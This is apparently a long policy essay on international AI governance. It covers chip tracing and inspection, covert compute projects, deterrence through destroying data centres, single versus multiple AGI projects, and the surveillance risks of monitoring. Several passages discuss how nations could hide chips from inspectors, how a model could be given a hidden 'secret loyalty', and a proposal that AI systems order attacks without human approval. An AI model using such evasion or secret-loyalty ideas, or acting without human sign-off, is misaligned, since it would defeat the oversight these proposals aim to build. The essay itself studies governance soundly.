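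## Would restrictions work if other countries carried on?

A government controls only the labs on its own territory. If the United States confined its researchers to guarded sites while China changed nothing, Chinese labs could take the lead. Dangerous models would arrive a little later, and Americans would have less say over how anyone built them. President Trump has resisted slowing AI down for this reason.

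Even people who want to stop frontier development accept much of this objection. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They estimate that if American companies paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Catching up would take longer if American companies only slowed down. If American labs had a seven-month lead and dropped to half speed while Chinese labs kept their present pace, the two would be level after 14 months.

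How far a country would fall behind also depends on the restriction. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules have too small an effect to decide the race. That is plausible for resident examiners, who mostly watch work that would happen anyway, but not for a sealed site, where vetting the staff could take years. China also requires AI models to be registered and tested. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes China's AI regulations as the most extensive in the world and finds that they have not dramatically slowed innovation.

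### How far behind is China?

Every model at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In April, CAISI (2026), the American government's testing body, estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with public weights. According to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a public ranking for front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see) and tied with Sol in a broader ranking. But the government testers' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the newest frontier models at cyberattacks.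 A lab can therefore catch up on popular tasks and still be well behind on dangerous ones.

The estimated gap also depends on how it is measured. China Daily, a state-run newspaper, put the performance gap at about 3% in October, the lowest on record, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). A percentage is hard to convert into months, because the last few points on a test can take a long time to gain. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* points out that even estimates in months vary, because labs release models at irregular intervals and two models rarely have the same score. These comparisons also leave out models that American labs have not released.

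The gap in compute is much wider. The AI Futures Project assumes that before any agreement the United States would hold 80% of the world's AI compute, China 8% and everyone else 12%, according to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. In 2025, Pilz and colleagues estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in known AI supercomputers and China 15%, though their list covered only a minority of the world's AI chips.

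### Would slowing America slow China too?

Some of China's progress depends on American models. Chinese labs can train their own models on answers from American ones, a practice called distillation. *America First* suggests that if this explains much of their progress, the United States could slow AI progress worldwide by slowing its own labs, without a treaty. Its author calls this speculation and wants someone to measure how much of each foreign model comes from American ones.

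The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, which means training on another model's answers, may explain why Kimi K3 is weak at cyberattacks. American companies filter out their models' most dangerous answers, so a model trained on the remaining answers will miss that material. But a lab with far less compute might do badly on the hardest tasks even without distillation.

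A better test began in November 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, says that Chinese companies had relied on smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented abroad and the outputs of American models, and that Washington and the American labs moved that month to block all three. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says that Chinese models may now fall up to nine months behind. If they do, that will be good evidence that they depend on the United States, but it won't show how much they depend on American models, because chips became scarcer at the same time.

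Distillation probably helps Chinese labs more with catching up than it would with taking the lead. But *America First* accepts that they have also invented techniques that American labs now use. Once they caught up, they could keep advancing on their own, though with much less compute. An American slowdown might therefore last longer than six months, but it would be rash to expect it to last for years.

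The form of the slowdown also matters. Foreign labs would have less to copy if new models stayed inside an isolated site, but more if a law made American labs publish their research.

### How would inspectors find the chips?

MIRI's draft treaty would trace chips much as Plan A does, through manufacturers and sales records, but to enforce a much stricter rule.

| | Plan A | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
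| New frontier models | Companies may train them up to a limit that both countries raise together | Nobody may train above 10^24 FLOP |
| Research | Companies publish it; governments limit dangerous methods | Governments ban research that advances frontier AI |
| Response to cheating | Destruction of the cheat's data centres | Diplomacy, then sanctions, then disruption of the project |
| Intended length | Until about 2040 | Until superintelligence is safe to build, possibly decades |

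The treaty Scher and colleagues propose would have police and intelligence agencies combine sales records with compulsory reporting, data on electricity use, whistleblowers' reports and inspections of suspicious sites. It would bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their theoretical speed, they would take about two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the treaty starts to require approval, and four years to reach 10^24.

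At first, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips to check that nobody was using them for forbidden training. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of this monitoring. Chips could also report their approximate location, but someone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake it.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic about simple methods. It argues that inspectors who could question staff, examine hardware and read digital records would make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide. This is persuasive for data centres that inspectors already know about, but they would still have to find the others.

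### Could a hidden project catch up?

The AI Futures Project expects inspectors to miss 1.5% of existing chips, which Astral Codex Ten treats as a share of China's chips. But a passage from the group's supplement, which a reader quotes below the group's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, estimates that China, with a year to prepare, could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the *world's* AI compute (an 80% interval) without giving the United States clear evidence. If China held 8% of the world's compute, the upper figure would be more than a sixth of China's total, so inspectors could find 98.5% of the world's chips and still miss a large part of China's.

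The AI Futures Project calculates that a project using the hidden chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion that gave its owner a decisive advantage. Its rule of thumb is that having a tenth of the compute makes an intelligence explosion about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. In one branch of the scenario, the hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while roughly 100 million are doing AI research elsewhere. The group's median estimate for the number of hidden H100-equivalents is 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance that someone discovers the chips.

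The table applies that rule, assuming that an unrestricted intelligence explosion would take one year. The group's own model is more detailed.

| Hidden chips (H100-equivalents) | Share of legal research compute | Pessimistic case (3.5 times) | Central case (6 times) | Optimistic case (8 times) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.5% | 18 years | 62 years | 120 years |
| 1.5 million | 1.5% | 10 years | 26 years | 44 years |

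More than a decade is therefore a reasonable result if the assumptions hold. One assumption is that nobody steals the weights of a legal model, since theft could save a covert project years of work. The AI Futures Project says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very unsure. Most of their doubt about the rule of thumb comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now.

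The table also assumes that the hidden team gets no outside help, but under Plan A it could read nearly all of the legal projects' research. Forethought points out that this would include methods that governments had judged too dangerous to use. The hidden team could adopt these methods immediately, even though legal projects would be barred from using them.

Plan A would rely on larger training runs instead of new methods, to limit how much published research helps a hidden team. If its limits on research failed, the team could learn of each breakthrough from publications, and a calculation based only on its chips would greatly underestimate what it could do.

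One reader doubts even the basic calculation, estimating that simulating a human brain takes about as much processing power as one H100 provides. On that estimate, 1.5 million hidden chips could run more than a million brains, so the hardware might be sufficient, but nobody knows how to write the program. Other readers doubt that either government would attempt a covert project if it feared AI enough to sign the deal, and they expect that spies would discover one.

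### Deterrence without a clear alarm

Inspectors can't punish the cheating they report. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one country raced to build superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the attempt, first through spying and cyberattacks and then, if necessary, through physical attacks on data centres. They argued that this threat already exists, because AI projects are easy to disrupt, and that governments should make deterrence more stable by agreeing what would provoke an attack.

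Plan A makes a similar threat part of the agreement and calls it Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep running. If either country caught the other cheating, it could stop sending the messages and destroy the other's data centres.

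Nuclear deterrence relies on radar that can detect a missile launch. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* and the discussion below it compare an AI violation to a launch that only a panel of disagreeing experts could confirm. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, also thinks deterrence is harder than the proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction acknowledge. Plan A's inspectors would help, since they could see far more than spies outside a building. But even if they agreed on what a lab was doing, they might disagree about whether it was dangerous.

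A slow decision to bomb a cheat could come too late, because the hardware added under Plan A would speed up an intelligence explosion. Forethought calculates that the world's compute would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and about a hundredfold again by 2040. If each tenfold increase made an intelligence explosion five times faster, one that would take a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A cheat could also copy its model weights and methods elsewhere before it was bombed.

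Forethought worries most that the injured country would not act. If China destroyed the American data centres, it would expect to lose its own, so it might prefer to join the race. Destroying the data centres would also leave China worse placed to win, because each country would keep some chips in storage in the old proportions. China's compute would fall from more than half of America's to about a tenth. To prevent a quick recovery, each side would also have to destroy the other's chip factories and robots, which could make up most of the economy by the late 2030s.

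Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the attack without human approval. This would remove human hesitation, but unless cheating were unmistakable, a false alarm could destroy two economies.

Forethought also suggests that developers stop adding chips and improve methods slowly, which would leave less hardware for a sudden race. The AI Futures Project agrees that limiting compute would be easier to enforce. However, unlike chips, better methods leak to covert projects, and larger models that reason in readable text may be safer than small, efficient ones that don't. Forethought still prefers to begin without the extra chips, because adding them later is much easier than persuading anyone to destroy them.

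### Are a few known sites safer?

Gathering frontier development on a few campuses makes inspection easier, because each government can keep a permanent team at every site and a large training run anywhere else is suspicious in itself. But attackers would also know where the campuses are, and losing one could set a country back by the year or two it takes to build another.

A rival could attack an AI project without missiles. Harris and Harris warn that China could tamper with many of the data centre components it makes for the United States. This exposure is a weakness for a secret national project, and the secrecy may make an attack more likely, because a rival that cannot see inside has to guess how close the project is to superintelligence and may assume the worst.

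Plan A deliberately leaves data centres exposed to attack by a rival power, but this works best with only two powers. If Europe caught up, Forethought expects that some European data centres would be within American reach and others within Chinese reach. The United States would then have to rely on China to destroy some of them, and could not stop a joint Chinese and European project. A campus that a rival can easily destroy may also be easier for terrorists to attack.

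Spreading development over many small sites would make it harder both to attack and to inspect. Researchers are working on ways to train one model across scattered clusters, so each site could look harmless by itself. Governments that want reliable inspections will probably have to accept some vulnerability and spend money protecting the sites against everyone else.

### Would China accept the deal, and who would settle disputes?

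*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that China would see any need for Plan A. American models may be about eight months ahead, but China leads in batteries, solar panels, electricity generation, industrial robots and many other technologies. To accept the plan, a confident, rising China would have to decide within a few years that only one of the most intrusive agreements in history could save it.

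A member of the AI Futures Project replied that if China caught up, or failed to see that a gap of a few months could be fatal, there would be significantly less reason to expect it to sign a deal. But the United States would then have more reason to want one. By the same logic, November's restrictions may make a deal more attractive to China and less attractive to the United States. They may also persuade China that it needs its own chips more than a treaty.

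Plan A would require a great deal from the United States too. Forethought says that by 2040 the American share of the world's working AI compute would fall to 35% and the Chinese share would rise to 20%. China would also have caught up on methods. If the deal collapsed and neither side carried out its threat, China would be in a much stronger position than it is today.

Officials in both countries would also want a procedure for settling disagreements before anyone destroyed a data centre. The plan has none, and its critic suspects that the omission is deliberate. With only two members, nobody could break a tie, and neither China nor the United States would want to give other countries the deciding vote.

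Even without such a procedure, the deal might improve on an uncontrolled race, as the AI Futures Project argues, but governments could refuse to sign it. The Baruch Plan stalled partly over whether countries could veto punishment. MIRI's draft at least has an executive council, beginning with the United States and China, though the two could deadlock there too.

The American and Chinese governments have both expressed concern about AI (ABC News, *As the world debates the risks of AI*, 2026), so they may be able to make some preparations before either is ready for a full treaty. IFP recommends using the two countries' existing talks on AI to prepare ways of checking compliance. The Center for American Progress urged them to use a meeting in September 2026 to begin gaining time. Either step would cost far less than moving data centres abroad.

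A deal between two countries would eventually not be enough. Scher and colleagues expect the next most advanced country in AI to catch up within a couple of years unless the agreement covers it too. They propose offering other countries security and access to AI, and imposing sanctions on those that refuse to join.

### When would it be too late?

*The Closing Window*, an August 2026 paper by Barnett of MIRI, identifies 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they later wanted to. For instance, chips could spread too widely to trace, or governments could refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. A government that expected a ban might stockpile chips in advance.

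Some of these problems can be reversed, though doing so has downsides. A country that has refused inspections can later accept them, but a more efficient training method can't be withdrawn once it is widely known. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three to 60 each year. Even at the slowest of these rates, a model that would take 10^26 FLOP to train today could be trained ten years from now on 16 H100s in under three days, provided the improvements worked on such small clusters.

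Barnett's most important threshold is the first model that is catastrophically dangerous or could help build one that is. Training such a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights might fit in a terabyte, and no government could prove to another that it had deleted every copy. Once such a model existed, inspectors would have to watch small clusters that they could previously ignore. Barnett therefore wants restrictions in place before anyone trains one.

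Barnett thinks existing models are below that threshold. This is debatable, since models already do much of the labs' research work. But the argument for preparing early does not depend on knowing exactly where the threshold is. Governments can start recording now where chips go, at fairly low cost, even if they never decide to stop anyone from using them.

### How would an agreement end?

Most proposals cover starting an agreement in much more detail than ending it. Plan A is meant to finish its work by about 2040, partly because its designers expect the deal to weaken over time. Astral Codex Ten cites the nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia, which lasted for decades before the last one expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years.

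In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) reviewed treaties on weapons and the environment and found none that specified when its purpose would be complete and the whole treaty would end. Most only include terms for a dissatisfied country to leave. An AI agreement also needs to specify when it would end, because companies and governments would want to know when they could resume development.

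A fixed end date for the restrictions is easy to check, but labs could spend the last year preparing to race, and AI might be no safer when the date arrived. A council of experts could judge the danger more accurately, but governments might not accept its verdict. Finke recommends combining the two. The agreement would run for a fixed period while a new organisation worked out the conditions for safe development. Governments would relax the limits in stages once those conditions were met.

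Countries could still withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, for example if an outsider was about to catch up. Finke suggests four months' notice, about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre, so that members could respond before the outsider overtook them. That works if a country has to build new data centres before it can race. Under Plan A it would already have them, and by 2033 the race might take two weeks, so a government planning to leave would have a strong reason not to give notice.

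## Who would gain power under each arrangement?

A government that decides where people may build frontier AI also helps decide who will control it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that, if AI progress speeds up enough, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government without anyone planning it. The table compares today's private labs with three alternatives.

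| Arrangement | Who controls the strongest models | Who can check them | How someone could abuse control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several private labs | Each lab's leaders and main shareholders | Rivals, customers, and regulators with limited access | A lab keeps its best model to itself and pulls far ahead |
| One national site | The president and the project's leaders | Congress, courts and inspectors, as far as secrecy allows | A president uses the models against opponents |
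| One international site | Member governments, according to their votes | Each member government | The largest member dominates, or the members combine against everyone else |
| Several labs with open research | Each lab, though others can copy its methods | Anyone, for the research; auditors, for the weights | Governments use the inspection system to spy on users |

Even with several labs, few people are in charge. Bostrom (2025) points out in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that Alphabet and Meta sell shares to the public, but small groups hold the controlling stakes. The Astral Codex Ten essay *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* expects the present race to leave only one winner by default, much as Google won internet search. Unlike Google, this company could collect what people now earn by working. Its government might then share the gains,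 seize the company or lose power to it.

### One project or several?

A single national project would remove one reason to hurry, the fear of losing to a domestic rival. In 2025, Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that a government project could set one list of dangers that would trigger a pause, without the risk that a domestic rival would ignore it.

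Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) accepts that Western companies would race less under a single project but doubts that the gain would be large. Teams inside one project can race each other, and regulation could slow several labs without merging them. Competition can also improve safety, because labs have a reason to look for faults in their rivals' models and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

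Pooling American chips in one project might lengthen the American lead over China, which would leave more time to slow down later. But China might respond by pooling its own chips, trying harder to steal the weights, or blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. And a government that had set up the project to beat China would find it politically hard to pause, even with a comfortable lead.

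The main objection to a single project is that it would remove rival labs, whose staff are best placed to expose wrongdoing because they have the skill to notice it and a reason to report it. Without them, a few insiders could more easily give a model a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden tendency to serve a particular person or group. A project with no competitors would also have little reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would probably work more closely with the White House, because a president can give one project far more attention than five.

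Amazon's report on Fable 5 in June is a small test of this argument. The government acted before anyone neutral had checked the report, which suggests that rivals are more useful for raising concerns than for determining whether those concerns are justified.

Forethought concludes that a single project is "probably net bad", but stresses that this is uncertain. The conclusion depends partly on its estimate that misaligned AI is less than 10% likely to cause catastrophe. Someone who puts that risk at 50% might accept more concentrated power to reduce racing even modestly.

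Some people think there is no real choice because rising costs will leave only one project anyway. Forethought answers that two projects can each cover their costs if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train. Governments could also limit the leader's advantage by requiring it to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute (compute adjusted for improvements in training methods).

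### Belfield's ranking

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares private projects, a national project, and a partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies.

| Property | Private | National | US-led allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Unlikely to provoke a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
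| Unlikely to provoke conflict | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Not prone to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Misuse here includes using AI to concentrate power or weaken democracy from within. A national project ranks last on preventing misuse, although it ranks first on security. The allied project does best on misuse because Belfield expects several governments to restrain one another.

The ranks are one researcher's judgements, and they don't show how large the differences are. An allied project that is slightly safer but almost impossible to set up would get the same ranks as one that is much safer and merely difficult. Belfield's closest model is the F-35 fighter programme, which the United States shares with several allies and which is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

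Another argument for sharing the project was that a trillion-dollar cluster would probably cost more than any company could afford. Five large companies have since committed more than $3 trillion together. Governments may still want a joint project to share control, but the need to share costs is weaker than it looked in 2024.

### How far would an international project share control?

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes voting rules for a project modelled on Intelsat, a treaty organisation that built a global satellite network and gave countries votes roughly in proportion to their investment. The United States would hold 52% of the new organisation. Eight other founders, chosen for their intelligence ties with the United States or their role in making chips, would share 15%. The rest would go to other countries and investors, though companies would get no votes.

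Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. These include which company builds the AI, when to release a model, and rules to stop the AI from being loyal to one country or person. If every share carried a vote, the nine founders would have 67%, just enough to outvote all the other members combined on major decisions. The rules would let America's allies restrain it, but would give most of the world's population very little say. The proposal's justification is that the United States would probably refuse to join with less influence.

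The proposal also includes physical safeguards. Half the chips would be outside the United States, whereas MAGIC would put its laboratory in one neutral place. The founders would each hold part of the encrypted model weights, and all would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres.

The author favours this kind of project only tentatively, and has become more hesitant since writing the proposal. One reason is that ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI systems behave as intended. If so, there is less need to accept a monopoly for the sake of safety.

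### Open global investment

Bostrom would spread ownership through the stock market, whether there is one AGI company or several. Each company would sell shares around the world, including to foreign governments, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. The host government could still block dangerous training or releases, but it would promise not to nationalise the companies or force foreigners to sell their shares.

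This arrangement would divide power between a company and a government, and each could refuse the other. It resembles the present one, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed. Bostrom warns about nationalised projects by noting that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and that Harry Truman did not know of it while he was vice president.

Bostrom also argues that shareholding would be fairer to the rest of the world. A project that belonged only to Americans would exclude about 95.8% of the world's population. He compares the two models using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. The coefficient is roughly 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership and would be about 0.96 for an American project, even if every American had an equal stake.

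That comparison is better evidence about who would get the money than about who would have control. Bostrom's example includes special shares with 1,000 votes each. Founders who held 1% of a company in those shares would have 91% of the votes if everyone else held ordinary shares. Bostrom says that the numbers are only illustrative and that votes should ideally be spread widely, but a founder who wanted to keep control would have strong reason to choose similar numbers.

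Bostrom suggests discouraging the host government from seizing a company by putting some data centres abroad and requiring regular coded messages from foreign governments to keep the American ones running. The system could tolerate a few missing messages, so no single country could stop the company, but two thirds of them together could. Foreign investors might also feel less need to race, though Bostrom doubts this would currently persuade America's rivals to abandon their own projects.

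### Safeguards inside a national project

If the United States did build a central project, Hastings-Woodhouse would let even junior technical staff call an emergency pause, but longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. The project's expert board would need a supermajority to approve each important stage, including the use of a new model inside the project.

Staff who disagreed with a decision could stay anonymous and have someone else argue their case before a panel. A special inspector general could audit the project, and a separate team with no responsibility for the schedule would estimate the risk of catastrophe. One model for the board is the agency that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons facilities. The president appoints its five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party.

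These rules mainly protect against a dangerous model. They would do less to stop a president from misusing a model that worked as intended, because the board would rule on technical safety and leave the strategic use of AI to others. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to prepare for an internal power grab, but does not try to fully solve the problem of concentrated power. Congress would need separate rules on what the government may ask the models to do, and people outside the president's control who could see the requests.

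### Could inspecting the chips mean watching everyone?

Plan A would keep several companies in business and let the public read their research, so its main danger to liberty comes from the inspections. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan would let governments tap data-centre cables and read the traffic. If people come to use AI to run businesses, design products and plan election campaigns, governments with that access would be able to see most of what society does.

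The plan provides for "zero data retention", under which an operator keeps no record of users' questions or the model's answers, but the critic says it would cap the number of chips that could work this way. The table converts the caps into chips per person, assuming a population of eight billion.

| Kind of use | Worldwide cap (H100-equivalents) | Share of the total | Chips per person |
|---|---|---|---|
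| Zero retention for consumers | 100,000 | 0.0001% | One for every 80,000 people |
| "Probabilistic" zero retention | 100 million | 0.1% | One for every 80 people |
| No zero retention | 100 billion | 99.9% | About 12 each |

The smallest cap is less than a tenth of the computing power at Colossus 2 today. If a small model on one chip could write 3,000 words a second, each person's share would be about 3,200 words a day, enough for a few questions but not for running a company. The plan's supporters say it calls for zero retention in consumer AI, and its authors have not disputed the critic's figures. Both descriptions can be true if people's private chats are not recorded but nearly all the work AI does is.

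The Astral Codex Ten essay calls the fear of a surveillance state exaggerated. It compares the chip rules to those for addictive medicines such as Xanax, whose makers and sellers have to register and accept inspections. Ordinary phones and laptops would need no licence, since training one frontier model on them would take 5% to 10% of the world's supply. This is a good answer to the claim that governments would have to search people's homes for chips, but not to the objection that inspectors at data centres would have access to the users' work as well as the hardware.

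AI companies already monitor some chats. After a mass shooting in Canada in February, OpenAI revealed that about a dozen employees had earlier debated whether to report the killer's chats to the police, and that the company had decided against it. One reader therefore asked what Plan A would change. Another answered that the American government now has to compel a company to hand over records, and needs a good reason to suspect wrongdoing, whereas under Plan A it could get the data through the hardware.

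Kokotajlo replied to the critic that surveillance would be even worse under every alternative the group had considered except Plan S, the complete halt. Without Plan A, he expects fewer companies and countries to have frontier AI, and the public to know less about how they train and regulate it. He also said Plan A would still work even if it allowed far more unrecorded use and dropped its ban on new open-weight models.

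If he is right, governments could drop much of the surveillance and keep the rest of the plan. Dropping the open-weight ban would be riskier. One co-author of the plan conceded that terrorists would probably use open-weight models to engineer pandemics eventually, and hoped that defences would be good enough by then.

Engineers are also looking for ways to inspect chips without reading what users write. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* suggests running models in a sealed part of the chip that can prove which program it ran while keeping the user's data encrypted. Inspectors could confirm that a safety filter was working without seeing the chats. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes recording network traffic but examining only random samples, on isolated computers inside the data centre. Only information both sides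 had agreed to share would leave the building.

These designs limit what an honest inspector learns, but they protect people less well from governments that agree to change the rules, because the taps would already be in place. The critic points out that under Plan A a country that cheats on chips could lose its data centres, but would face no comparable penalty for breaking the promise of privacy.

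### The version that keeps the power

One reader of that critique concluded more generally that for any plan that reduces the danger from AI and also shares power, there is a nearly identical plan in which the people carrying it out keep the power for themselves. For example, Washington and Beijing would still get the inspections and the slowdown from Plan A without its privacy rules. The reader asked why they would choose the version that also protected everyone else.

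A defender of Plan A answered that power can be concentrated to different degrees, and that several governments, some of them democratic, would be much less bad than a single dictator. The reader thought only Plan S could avoid the problem. But a halt also has a close variant in which governments stop the companies while secretly exempting their own armed forces.

Shared shutdown keys, data centres in several countries and divided model weights all make it harder for one government to take over. They protect less against governments acting together, because ordinary citizens would hold none of the keys and would have to rely on courts, elections and competing companies. According to the Astral Codex Ten essay, if Plan A worked as intended, there would be about ten companies in three to six countries by 2035, each with at least a quarter of the leader's compute. One reader hoped that the companies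 would compete on privacy, and that European governments would audit one another because none would want the others reading its secrets. The critic doubted that foreigners would get the same protection.

The essay also concedes that a government might ban new open-weight models and never require companies to publish their research. Congress could make this harder by putting both rules in one law and having the ban lapse whenever the publication rule was not in force. A later Congress could still separate them, but only by a public vote.
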